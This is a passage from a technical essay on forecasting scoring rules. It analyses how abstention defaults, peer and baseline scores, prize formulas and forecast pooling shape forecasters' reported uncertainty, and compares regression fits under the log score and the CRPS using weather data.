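The default has no effect on what the answer should be. Once the forecaster decides to answer, d drops out of the calculation, and a proper score still rewards reporting Q. (Prizes and ranks can break this separation, because they depend on more than one forecaster's sum.)

Some tests make the threshold explicit. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tells language models the scoring rule: for a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure. The paper also uses a scale on which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention t. The threshold is the same on both scales because it depends only on the ratio of the gaps between the abstention score and the other two scores.

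A proper score can therefore encourage honest reports from those who answer while giving others good reason not to answer. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies this problem for a decision maker who pays an expert for a forecast. The expert also cares about the decision, so the value of staying silent depends on what the decision maker would do without advice. Under the paper's stricter condition on payments, the expert must never expect to lose by taking part, whatever the expert believes the decision maker would otherwise do.

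### Where zero falls on the scale

A CRPS or Brier score of zero is perfect, so a forecaster who got zero for skipping would skip every question with any uncertainty in it. The same is true of the log score on yes-or-no questions, which can't rise above zero. On numeric questions, the log score can be positive or negative, and its sign depends on the unit of measurement.

A normal forecast with the right centre and the right standard deviation σ has an expected log score of

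−ln σ − ½ ln(2πe) = −ln σ − 1.419.

The expected score is positive only if σ is below 0.242 units. Suppose a forecaster predicts a share price with a standard deviation of 5 dollars. If the contest measures prices in dollars, the expected score is −3.03 and the forecaster should skip. If it measures the same forecast in hundreds of dollars, σ is 0.05, the expected score is +1.58, and the forecaster should answer. A contest that mixed units would therefore favour some subjects over others for no good reason. For example, it would discourage a temperature forecast with a standard deviation of 2 degrees (−2.11) and encourage a forecast of national income with a standard deviation of 0.1 trillion dollars (+0.88).

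The baseline score removes the dependence on units. A flat forecast always scores zero, the same as skipping. Because the score is proper, an honest report has an expected score at least as high as the flat forecast's, so a calibrated forecaster never gains by skipping, on average. The expected gain from answering still depends on the range that the question's author chose. If the range has closed ends, a forecast with a spread of 5 dollars has an expected baseline score of about +79 on a range 100 dollars wide and +44 on one 50 dollars wide.

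Overconfident forecasters can score below zero. If the true spread is a tenth of the range, a forecast with half the right width has an expected score of about +4, compared with +44 at the right width, and one with a quarter of the right width has a negative expected score. But a forecaster who suspects overconfidence does better by widening the distribution than by skipping the question. In practice, most answers have scored above zero. Metaculus reports an average baseline score of +13 and a median of +14 on its numeric questions, as of November 2023.

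A peer score of zero means doing as well as the other entrants, and a calibrated forecaster can expect to score below that if the others have better information. Suppose the forecaster's calibrated spread is 20% of the range and the others' is 10%. The forecaster can expect a baseline score of about +10 and, if Metaculus halves peer scores on numeric questions, a peer score of about −35. This forecaster should therefore expect to gain by answering if a contest adds up baseline scores, but to do better by skipping if it adds up peer scores.

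This only works if the others' forecasts are hidden. A forecaster who could see them would learn from them, and would then expect the updated belief to do at least as well as those forecasts.

### Flat forecasts and copied ones

An entrant can therefore submit a forecast that is effectively a skip. Under the baseline score, a flat forecast scores zero, the same as no forecast. Under the peer score, the equivalent is copying the crowd, which usually scores better than skipping. Suppose the copier reports the average of the other entrants' densities. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so the copier's peer score can't be negative for any outcome. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove the same result for the Brier score measured against other forecasters in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. An entrant who knows nothing about a question should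 therefore predict the crowd's average instead of skipping it.

A third entrant that averaged the densities of the narrow and wide car forecasts would have had a log score of −7.02 for Tesla's actual quarter. The other two entrants' scores averaged −8.60, so the third entrant would have beaten that average by 1.58 nats without any information of its own. This gain is largest at outcomes where the two forecasts disagree most, and zero where their densities are equal.

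Metaculus's published crowd forecast is a time-weighted median, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it, but Metaculus says the median's peer score is positive because the median beats most of the forecasters behind it. Sempere and Lawsen's *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* reports that under the site's older points system, one of the two, who was among its top 50 forecasters, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the median on every question. The paper adds that copying slows the crowd forecast's reaction to news, because copied forecasts count towards it until the forecasters update them.

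Hiding the crowd forecast is one defence against copying it. An early Metaculus tournament guide describes a bot that copies the community median. The median is hidden for the first two days of a question, so the bot can't forecast; for the next two days, it copies the median of 55%. Under the current rules, the time before a forecaster's first forecast counts as zero, so the hidden period makes a copier skip part of the question. However, this period usually lasts only two or three days.

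Placeholders also affect measured interval widths and coverage. On a question with two open ends, the flat forecast's central 90% interval is the whole range, so it covers the outcome whenever the question's author chose a wide enough range. Many flat forecasts can make a group look cautious. Copied forecasts repeat the crowd's width and coverage.

### How skipping changes observed width and coverage

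Skipping can change the observed distributions even if no forecaster changes a report. Suppose a model's central estimates are right, outcomes vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the contest uses the raw log score with zero for a skip. The model misjudges the standard deviation, estimating and reporting 0.2 on a random half of the questions and 0.45 on the rest.

| Reported spread | Log score the model expects | Average log score it would get | Coverage of its 90% intervals |
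|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.19 | −0.43 | 73% |
| 0.45 | −0.62 | −0.34 | 99% |

If the model answers everything, its 90% intervals cover about 86% of outcomes. If it answers only when it expects a positive score, it submits none of its forecasts with a spread of 0.45, so coverage falls to 73% and the average reported spread falls from 0.325 to 0.2. An observer who saw only the submitted forecasts would conclude that the model is badly overconfident, though across all the questions some of its intervals are too narrow and others too wide.

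The effect is related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. A reported spread can be small because the question is easy or because the model has underestimated its uncertainty, and a threshold on expected score admits both kinds of forecast. In this example, every small spread is an underestimate. The model submits these narrow forecasts, which score −0.43, and withholds the wide ones, which would have scored −0.34. It still gains by skipping the wide ones, because a skipped question scores zero and even a forecast with the true spread of 0.3 has an expected score of −0.22. The best policy under this default would therefore be to skip every question.

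Changing the units can remove the effect entirely. If the contest used a unit ten times larger, the reports would be 0.02 and 0.045, the model's expected score would be positive for both, and observed coverage would return to 86%.

The effect is also weaker when questions differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose half the questions have a true spread of 0.03 and half 0.3, in the original units, and the model misjudges both by the same factors as before. It answers all the easy questions, but only the hard ones where it reports a spread of 0.2. Coverage is about 81%. If the model judged every spread correctly, skipping would make the observed forecasts narrower on average but leave coverage at 90%, so a fall in average width is not evidence of overconfidence in a contest that allows skipping. A fall in coverage is evidence that the submitted forecasts are overconfident, but not that the model's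 forecasts would be overconfident if it answered every question.

Under the baseline score, a model that reports its own belief never expects to score below zero, so it answers every question and the selection effect disappears. The effect can return under the peer score. If the model can't see the other forecasts but expects them to score as well as a calibrated forecast with a spread of 0.3, it answers when its own belief has a spread of 0.2 and skips when the spread is 0.45.

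### Averages, worst scores and group scores

Instead of adding up scores with a zero for each skip, organisers can average over the answered questions only, enter the worst possible score for a skip, or enter the other forecasters' typical score. The table follows one forecaster through four questions under each rule. All forecasts are calibrated normal distributions. The forecaster can't see the others' forecasts but knows how wide they are likely to be.

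| Own spread | Others' spread | Expected log score | Expected lead over others | Sum, zero for a skip | Average over answered questions | Sum, worst score for a skip | Sum, others' score for a skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | +0.88 | +0.41 | answer | answer | answer | answer |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | +0.19 | −0.29 | answer | skip | answer | skip |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.50 | +0.22 | skip | skip | answer | answer |
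| 0.8 | 0.5 | −1.20 | −0.47 | skip | skip | answer | skip |
| **Average spread observed** | | | | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The same forecaster's distributions look almost four times as wide under one rule for skipped questions as under another. Its coverage is 90% under every rule because it judges every spread correctly. The model that reports a spread of 0.2 or 0.45 would show 86% coverage if skipped questions got the worst score, and could show 73% under any of the other three rules.

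If forecasters are scored by their average over the questions they answer, answering helps only when they expect to beat their own average so far. Answering all four questions gives an expected average of −0.16. Dropping the widest forecast raises it to +0.19. The next widest is then below the average, so dropping it helps too, and this continues until only the easiest question is left. Sempere and Lawsen prove the corresponding result for the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster whose average is p(1 − p), with p below one half, should answer only if the event's probability is below p or above 1 − p, even if they know the probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, they should answer only if the probability is below 10% or above 90%. A forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen their average whatever the outcome, because even the better of the two possible scores is above 0.09.

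Measuring scores against the crowd's doesn't fix this. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen, the forecaster's Brier score can beat the crowd's by only a few thousandths. According to Sempere and Lawsen, good forecasters beat the crowd by about 0.05 or more on average, so answering would lower such a forecaster's average. The forecaster would then withhold a forecast that is more accurate than the crowd's. If scores were summed instead of averaged, the small improvement would still help the forecaster.

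Metaculus first ranked forecasters by average peer score, which rewarded luck. It then required 30 answered questions, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Its final rule fills in zeros until a forecaster has 40 questions. Up to 40, the divisor is fixed, so the ranking works like a sum with a zero default, and any answer with a positive expected score helps. Beyond 40, the ranking is an ordinary average again, which Metaculus acknowledges may discourage strategic users from answering. It has suggested letting users choose, before their first forecast on a question, whether that question counts.

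Late answers lower the average too. Suppose a forecaster who averages +20 over 40 questions starts forecasting a 41st halfway through the period it is open, and scores +20 at every moment from then on. The missed half counts as zero, so the forecaster gets +10 for the question and the average falls to about 19.8. Weighting each question by the time the forecaster was active would keep the average at 20.

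Averaging scores over time can also change the best report, and in this case filling in zeros makes the true probability the best report again. Consider a two-day question on an event that has a 20% chance of happening on the first day and can't happen afterwards. The question resolves early if the event happens. Averaging the log score only over the days before resolution gives the first-day forecast full weight if the event happens and half weight if it doesn't. The best first-day report is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 33%. Metaculus avoids this by entering zeros between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date, so the first day has the same weight whether or not the event happens, and the best report is 20%. Forecasters don't choose these zeros, so the zeros don't affect who takes part.

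A worst-score default removes the incentive to be selective, because no answer can score worse than a skip. It also rewards placeholder forecasts from people who have nothing to add, and these can widen the observed distributions or repeat the crowd's. Its main drawback is how heavily it penalizes a skip. On Metaculus's numeric questions the worst possible baseline score is −230, so someone who missed one question through illness would lose as much as about 18 average answers gain. Compulsory participation has a similar effect on the set of forecasts. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes this requirement in the geopolitical tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2011, where the competing research teams had to submit a forecast on every open question every day.

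The Good Judgment Project, which won that tournament, gave individual forecasters more freedom by letting them choose their questions. It filled in the gaps with a score from the group. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that a person working alone who skipped a question received the median score of others in the same experimental condition, while a team member received the median score of the teammates who had answered. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) instead describes the default as the average Brier score of others in the condition. Both papers say that this rewarded people for answering when they thought they could beat the others.

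The choice between median and average matters because a few terrible forecasts can move an average a long way. If five people have Brier scores of 0.04, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.81, the median is 0.09 and the average is 0.23. Someone who expects to score 0.15 does better by skipping if skips receive the median, and by answering if they receive the average. Giving skips the average is equivalent to adding up peer-style scores with zero for a skip, so copying the crowd's average forecast is again at least as good as skipping. If skips receive the median, copying can be worse. For example, if two people say 90%, a third says 0%, and the event happens, skipping scores 0.01 while copying the average forecast of 60% scores 0.16.

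A default based on the group cancels out a question's difficulty, so people answer where they know more than the others, which is probably what an organiser wants. In the table, the forecaster answers the question with a spread of 0.4, because the others know even less about it, and skips the easier one with a spread of 0.2. But people must guess how good the others are, and overconfident people will overestimate how they compare and answer too often.

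Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, report that almost 66% of the possible forecasts in the project were missing, across more than 4,300 forecasters and over 300 events. They assume that people chose questions strategically, favouring subjects they knew and events that looked easy, which would make them seem more skilled than they were. But people may also have skipped questions because they lacked time or interest, and the missing share doesn't show how many were skipped strategically. The project paid volunteers a fixed sum for the season if they answered at least 25 questions, whatever their accuracy, so the default score affected their standing but not their pay. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, ask whether good and bad forecasters choose different questions. If they do, their choices would be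 evidence of their skill.

The researchers left the filled-in scores out of their published results. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) standardised the scores within each question so that they could compare people who had answered different questions. This corrects for difficulty, but it can't restore forecasts that people withheld because they felt unsure. Moore and colleagues found that forecasters' average confidence in the outcome they thought most likely was 65.4%, and that they were right 63.3% of the time. If people skipped the questions they felt least sure about, that selection could explain some of the small gap, even among people who would have been calibrated if they had answered every question.

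## How totals, ranks and prizes change the best report

A forecaster who wants the highest expected total of proper scores should report honestly on every question. But many contests give a prize to whoever has the highest total, or use a formula to divide a prize pool. Write T for the total and g(T) for the reward. If g is a straight line, the reports that maximise the expected total also maximise the expected reward. If g curves upwards or jumps at a threshold, the spread of possible totals matters as well as their average, and a forecaster may gain by giving up some expected score to change that spread.

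### A duel on one question

Suppose two forecasters predict a number that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Both have the right centre, and the higher log score wins. One honestly reports a standard deviation of 1, and the other reports r, which is less than 1. If z is the outcome's distance from the centre, the narrow forecaster wins whenever

z² < 2r² ln(1/r) / (1 − r²).

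With r = 0.95, the narrow forecaster wins if the outcome lands within 0.97 standard deviations of the centre, which happens 67% of the time. With r = 0.7, the limit is 0.83 standard deviations and the narrow forecaster wins 59% of the time. But both narrow forecasts score worse on average. The forecaster with r = 0.95 wins by at most 0.05 nats, but loses by 0.43 if the outcome is three standard deviations from the centre.

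The table shows how often a forecaster with the wrong width beats the honest one, on a single question and on total score over 10 or 100 independent questions.

| Reported spread divided by true spread | Log score lost per question (nats) | Wins on 1 question | Wins over 10 | Wins over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.164 | 59% | 26% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 67% | 51% | 38% |
| 1.05 | 0.002 | 31% | 40% | 35% |
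| 1.3 | 0.058 | 26% | 23% | 3% |

A forecast that is 5% too narrow loses about as many points on average as one that is 5% too wide, but the narrow forecast wins two-thirds of single questions and the wide one less than a third. A developer who compares models by the share of questions each one wins will therefore tend to favour forecasts that are too narrow.

Median scores have the same bias. The normal forecast with the best median log score has 67% of the true width, because half of all outcomes land within 0.67 standard deviations of the centre. Its 90% intervals cover only 73% of outcomes. A forecast with half the true width also has a slightly better median than the honest forecast (−1.14 compared with −1.15), although its average score is 0.81 nats per question lower.

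If both forecasters want to win the duel, each gains by reporting a slightly narrower distribution than the other, until both reach 67% of the true width. If either then goes narrower or wider, that forecaster's chance of winning falls below 50%.

A forecaster who can also change the distribution's shape can beat an honest rival almost every time. For example, the forecaster can cut the density in the outermost 1% of the honest distribution to a tenth and spread the freed probability over the rest in proportion. The new forecast beats the honest one by 0.009 nats on 99% of questions and loses by 2.3 nats on the others, for an average loss of 0.014 nats per question. Its 90% intervals still cover 89% of outcomes, so coverage may barely change even when the win rate is very high.

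Winning by a large margin is harder. If q is the honest density and p is any other, the ratio p/q has an expected value of 1, so p beats q by at least g nats with a probability of at most e^(−g). If an entrant is 2 nats behind an honest leader who holds the same belief about the last question, the entrant's chance of catching up is at most 13.5%, and an honest report would give no chance. To reach 13.5%, the entrant must put all the probability on a region they believe has a 13.5% chance of containing the outcome. For a normal distribution, this could be the area within 0.17 standard deviations of the centre, or everything more than 1.1 standard deviations above it.

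### Prizes based on the square of the total

Under its current tournament rule, Metaculus gives each entrant a share of the prize pool proportional to the square of their summed peer scores, and nothing if the sum is negative. If an entrant's score has mean μ and standard deviation σ on each of n independent questions, then

E[T²] = (nμ)² + nσ².

The first term comes from the expected total, and the second from variance. With μ = 10 and σ = 50, over 300 questions, the terms are 9,000,000 and 750,000, so variance supplies about 8% of the expected square. Over 20 questions they are 40,000 and 50,000, and variance supplies about 56%. (The formula also counts the squares of negative totals, which earn nothing. Leaving them out lowers the 20-question figure by about 5%.)

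Risks therefore need much less extra variance to be worthwhile in a short contest than in a long one. Suppose an entrant can raise the standard deviation of their score per question above 50 by giving up one point of average score per question. Over 20 questions, this raises the expected square of the total score if the new standard deviation is more than about 54. Over 300 questions, it would have to reach about 91.

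How much an entrant should narrow the reported distributions depends on the number of questions. Suppose an entrant always has the right centre, and their honest forecasts beat the others' average log score by 0.2 nats per question. For simplicity, suppose also that the others' average is the score of a forecast with the right centre and 1.69 times the right width, and that the rest of the prize calculation is fixed. Over 20 questions, the entrant gets the highest expected square by reporting about 90% of the true width. This raises the expected square by 6% and lowers the coverage of 90% intervals to 86%. Over 300 questions, the best width is about 99.5% of the true width.

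Metaculus describes its rule as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, and these figures support that for an entrant who expects to beat the others. For an entrant who expects only to match them, μ is zero and the whole expected prize comes from variance, however many questions there are. Even a correlation of 0.02 between scores on different questions would raise variance's share of the expected square over 300 questions from 8% to 37%. Metaculus can reduce this problem by giving highly correlated questions less weight.

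An older Metaculus rule created a stronger incentive to gamble. It made prizes proportional to the exponential of an entrant's total log score relative to the crowd's median, multiplied by a measure of participation (Metaculus, 2022). The exponential undoes the logarithm, so each yes-or-no question multiplies the entrant's claim on the pool by the probability they gave to the actual answer, divided by the crowd's. If the entrant believes the probability is 60% and the crowd gives 50%, an honest report multiplies the claim by 1.04 on average. Reporting close to 100% multiplies it by almost 1.2 on average, but with a 40% chance of losing nearly all of it. Metaculus based the rule on Kelly betting, a strategy for growing a gambler's money as fast as possible in the long run. Honesty is best for an entrant who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of the claim, but not for one who wants the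 most money on average and is too small to affect the pool.

### Leaders and stragglers

When only the highest total wins, the best strategy depends on whether an entrant expects to finish ahead or behind. Suppose the final gap between an entrant and the best rival is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 20 points. An entrant who expects to finish 20 points behind wins 16% of the time. A change that lowers the entrant's expected score by two points but raises the standard deviation of the gap to 25 increases this to 19%. An entrant who expects to finish 20 points ahead wins 84% of the time, and the same change would lower that to 76%. Losing two points on average to reduce the standard deviation to 15 would instead raise this entrant's chance of winning to 88%.

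The spread that matters is the spread of the difference between the two scores. A leader can reduce it by moving towards the rival's forecast, whether that forecast is wider or narrower than the leader's own. The entrant who is behind has to report something different from the leader to catch up.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyses two forecasters who report the probability of a single event and care partly about a proper score and partly about beating each other. They typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, so forecasters whose beliefs are well calibrated can appear overconfident. A decision maker who understands this incentive can correct the reports to recover calibrated probabilities. Lichtendahl and Winkler also propose a strictly proper joint scoring rule, based on sharing business between the forecasters,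 that makes them cooperate.

This model covers only one event, and forecasters have often assumed that honest reporting becomes the best strategy as the number of events grows. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that this can fail for any number of events. Their counterexample has independent yes-or-no events, a quadratic score (one minus the squared error) and one forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The others know only a 50% base rate. If the others report roughly what they believe, the true probabilities are all 10% or 90%, and there are at least 32 events, the informed forecaster is more likely to win by reporting 30% or 70% than by staying close to the truth.

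To beat rivals who say 50% every time, an honest leader needs 23 of 32 events to go the likelier way, while a hedging leader needs only 20. Hedging raises the chance of winning only slightly, since the honest leader already wins more than 99.9% of the time. But it distorts the forecasts a lot, and a leader that far ahead has little reason to avoid doing so.

Monroe and colleagues also find that two competitors report nearly honestly when each is sufficiently uncertain about the other's reports and thinks the contest is close, with roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning. Adding questions helps only while these conditions hold, because a lasting difference in skill eventually separates the totals. With more than two entrants, each has to beat the best of the others, so even good forecasters may have a reason to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less information on leaderboards,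 so that entrants don't know how far ahead or behind they are. They leave contests that use the log score as an open problem.

Simulations by Sempere and Lawsen give some idea of how large the effect is for numeric questions. They simulated a contest with five questions and 30 other entrants, using Metaculus's scoring rule at the time. A forecaster who knew the true distributions and reported them honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Shifting the centre and changing the spread on one question raised this to 16.2%, and changing only the spread on two questions raised it to 17.3%. These gains are probably a little overstated, because each is the best result from a grid of noisy simulations. After about ten questions, the gain from distorting one question was much smaller.

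### Winning by luck

A contest can favour less accurate forecasters even if everyone reports honestly. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 contestants who forecast 100 yes-or-no events and were scored by squared error. Their typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

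The best forecasters in this simulation give almost identical answers, so they get almost identical scores. Less accurate contestants score worse on average, but their scores vary more, and there are so many of them that some get lucky. Aldous gives the example of 100 events that all have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25, where lower is better. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% has an expected score of 26 with a standard deviation of about 1, and so roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. For someone who randomly says 30% or 70%, the expected score is 29 with a standard deviation of 1.83. Among 300 contestants, a few will score about three standard deviations below their expected score, so Aldous expects a winning score of around 23.

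The paradox depends on the contestants' errors being independent. Real forecasters use much of the same evidence and often err in the same direction, so a weaker forecaster is less likely to win by luck. The effect also weakens if nobody is close to perfect. When the smallest typical error was 15 points instead of zero, the better forecasters won more often, though less reliably than one might expect. Aldous warns against treating a win as strong evidence of skill, but offers no new scoring rule.

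Asking more questions also makes the better forecaster more likely to win. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10% has a 16% chance over 100 questions of beating one who knows the true probabilities, but only a 2% chance over 400.

Luck has a different effect if entrants' distributions differ only in spread. If many honest entrants report normal distributions with the right centre but a wide range of spreads, the highest total log score goes to the entrant whose spread is closest to the typical size of the errors that happened to occur. Over 20 questions, the winner's spread is between 79% and 119% of the true spread in 80% of contests. Over 300 questions, that range is about 95% to 105%. Luck alone can therefore make the winning distributions too narrow or too wide, with only a slight tendency towards too narrow.

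### Contests that reward honest reports

Competition need not distort forecasters' reports if the organiser can pay every entrant. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) describes a scheme that pays each forecaster their own score minus the average of the others' scores. Honest reporting remains optimal under this scheme, which is the idea behind the peer score. Other ways of rescaling scores within a group lack this guarantee. However, half the entrants may have to pay in, and an organiser with a single prize can't divide it this way.

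Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, study entrants who care only about winning one prize. They prove that a contest without randomness can never make honesty strictly better than every alternative. A set of entrants and outcomes allows only finitely many patterns of who wins, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must lead to exactly the same result. Their solution is a lottery. With n entrants and a proper score S that always lies between 0 and 1, entrant i wins with probability

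1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − average of the others' scores).

The entrants' chances of winning add up to 1, and each entrant's chance rises linearly with their own score, so under a proper score they do best by reporting their true beliefs. With several questions, the organiser averages each entrant's chances across them. Honest reporting is still best even if the questions are correlated or the entrants would learn from one another's forecasts. The drawback is that in a contest with n entrants, no one's chance can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time.

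A second version runs a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Honest reporting remains optimal if entrants also believe the questions are independent, so that information about one doesn't change their beliefs about another.

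The log score can't be used in these lotteries because its penalty is unlimited, and a chance of winning can't fall below zero. Witkowski and colleagues prove a more general result about contests that treat entrants alike and in which the chances of winning change smoothly with the reports. If the score is unbounded, no such contest can both make honesty strictly optimal and always give the forecaster with the better expected score the better chance of winning. An organiser who wants honest distributions for a number could instead use the CRPS on a question with a closed range. If the range has length 1, the CRPS lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives a suitable score for the lottery.

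*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with n entrants, the question-by-question lottery needs a number of questions that grows like n log n to reliably pick a forecaster close to the best. The paper proposes a different lottery, in which an entrant's chance of winning is proportional to e^(η × total score). A small η keeps the chances from changing sharply with any one report, so entrants stay close to their beliefs. With a quadratic score, any report more than 4η from the entrant's belief is worse for the entrant than some other report. The number of questions this lottery needs grows only like log n. The proof assumes independent yes-or-no events and entrants whose beliefs don't depend on what the others report.

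The guarantees still require very long contests. With 100 entrants and the η used in the proof, the formula gives about 166,000 questions for a 95% chance of picking someone whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. Fewer may be enough in practice, but over 100 questions with that η, a perfect forecaster's chance of winning is only 1.28 times that of someone who was completely wrong on every question. Sempere and Lawsen describe the same trade-off for lotteries in general. Entrants have little reason to work on their forecasts if the chance of winning depends too weakly on score, but the incentive to gamble returns if it depends too strongly.

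### Averaging forecasts

Forecasters may also care about the score of a group forecast that includes their own. The usual way to combine distributions is to average their densities, which statisticians call a linear pool. Gneiting and Ranjan show in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) that this tends to make distributions wider relative to the outcomes. They cite Hora's 2004 proof that an average of two different calibrated densities is never calibrated. They had reported a similar problem in 2010 with averages of probabilities for yes-or-no events.

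Suppose an outcome is the sum of three independent parts, each with variance 1. One forecaster knows the first part and another knows the second. Each honestly reports a normal distribution centred on the part they know, with variance 2, and both are calibrated. The average of their two distributions has a typical variance of 2.5, which is the 2 that each reports plus 0.5 for the distance between their centres. But the variance of outcomes around the average distribution's centre is only 1.5, so that distribution's 90% intervals cover about 96% of outcomes.

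If both forecasters reported a standard deviation of 1 instead of 1.41, the variance of the average would match the errors. A member of an ensemble whose reward depends only on the combined forecast may therefore do best by reporting a distribution that is too narrow on its own. In this example, each member's 90% intervals would cover 76% of outcomes. The adjustment depends on how much the members' information differs. Two members who know the same things and report the same distribution need no adjustment, and if members are already overconfident, averaging can bring the width closer to correct.

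This widening can also offset the exaggeration that contests encourage. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others that, in one model, a simple average of strategically exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They add that better ways of combining honest forecasts can correct for the problem.

One correction rescales each distribution around its own median by a factor c before averaging. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, recommends c below 1 when the members are calibrated or underconfident, and 1 or more when they are overconfident. In the three-part example, c would be about 0.71. The beta-transformed pool instead averages the cumulative curves and then transforms the result with a beta distribution's cumulative curve, whose parameters the statistician fits to past data. With either correction, the organiser can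 score each member separately under a proper rule and then adjust the width of the combined forecast. The separate scoring gives members a reason to report their own uncertainty.

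## Regression models fitted under the log score and under the CRPS

An algorithm fits most forecasting models to past data, whereas contest entrants choose their reports. A researcher can therefore fit the same model to the same data under the log score and again under the CRPS, and attribute any difference in the width of the predicted distributions to the score. In theory, the two fits differ only if the model can't express the true distribution or the data are limited, and usually at least one of these is true.

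### Temperature forecasts in central Europe

In 2005, Tilmann Gneiting and others proposed a way to correct sets of weather-model runs, which are often biased and too similar. Their method produces a normal distribution whose centre depends on the average of the runs and whose width depends on how much the runs differ. They fitted the coefficients by minimising the CRPS, and found that fitting with the log score made the distributions too wide. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, attribute this to the log score's greater sensitivity to outliers.

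The sensitivity is easy to see for normal forecasts that all have the same spread σ. If a miss is the outcome minus the forecast's centre, the best spread satisfies

log score: σ² = average of miss²

CRPS: average of exp(−miss²/(2σ²)) = 1/√2.

One large miss can dominate the average log score and widen the fitted spread, whereas under the CRPS, once a miss is many σ, making it larger barely changes the spread. Suppose that the errors in temperature forecasts usually have a standard deviation of 1 degree, but a 30-day training period includes one miss of 5 degrees. The fitted spread is then 1.34 degrees under the log score and 1.07 under the CRPS. If the miss had been 10 degrees, the spread would be 2.07 under the log score and still 1.07 under the CRPS.

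Gebetsberger and colleagues compared the two scores on much more data. They used temperatures from 11 weather stations in Austria, Germany, Italy and Switzerland between 2011 and 2016, and 50-run forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for 6 to 96 hours ahead in three-hour steps. They fitted a separate regression for each station and lead time, 311 in all, with 581,076 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. The centre of each distribution depended on the average of the runs and the time of year. The logarithm of its spread was a linear function of the logarithm of the runs' standard deviation. They tested every model on data left out of its fitting.

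They examined one Alpine station in detail. With a normal distribution, the CRPS produced narrower 90% intervals than the log score at every lead time. At some lead times, the log score's intervals covered more than 90% of outcomes and the CRPS's covered less than 90%. Coverage was further from the stated level for the 66% intervals than for the 90% intervals, especially under the log score. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, the histogram of probability integral transforms had a hump in the middle under both scores, with a larger hump under the log score. The CRPS's histogram also had peaks near 0.05 and 0.95, which gave it a W shape. The CRPS fit was therefore better calibrated in the middle of the distribution and worse in the tails, and neither score produced a calibrated forecast.

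Replacing the normal distribution with a Student's t, whose tails can be heavier, removed most of the difference. The two scores then gave similar widths and coverage, and both histograms for the 24-hour forecasts were nearly flat. Across all stations and lead times, the Student's t improved the average log score in 97% of the regressions fitted under the log score, and the average CRPS in 80% of those fitted under the CRPS. But at 18 hours ahead, with all stations combined, the Student's t put too much probability in the tails, while a logistic distribution gave nearly perfect calibration.

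Weather data can't show whether the distribution family causes the difference, because nobody knows the true distribution. Gebetsberger and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 simulations, each with 5,000 forecasts and outcomes, with errors similar to those at the Alpine station. They drew the outcomes from logistic distributions. When they fitted a logistic model, the median estimates under both scores recovered the true coefficients, and the log score's estimates varied slightly less between simulations. When they fitted a normal model, both scores still recovered the coefficients for the centre, but the log score gave a wider spread than the CRPS.

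The two equations above show how large this difference would be with unlimited data. Fitting under the log score gives a spread equal to the standard deviation of the outcomes, which is 1.81 times the logistic distribution's scale parameter. Fitting under the CRPS gives a spread of 1.70 times that parameter, which is 6% smaller. The coverage of the two fits is as follows.

| Stated level | Coverage under the log score | Coverage under the CRPS |
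|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| 66% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 97.5% |

This is the pattern at the Alpine station on a smaller scale. The distribution fitted under the log score has the right standard deviation but is too wide in the middle, and fitting under the CRPS improves the middle but makes the tails worse. In simulations, the normal model's histogram still had a clear W shape even with 50,000 outcomes, while the difference between the two logistic fits disappeared. Gebetsberger and colleagues therefore don't recommend one score over the other, but treat a disagreement between the two fits as a sign that the distribution family is wrong.

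### Survival times from hospital records

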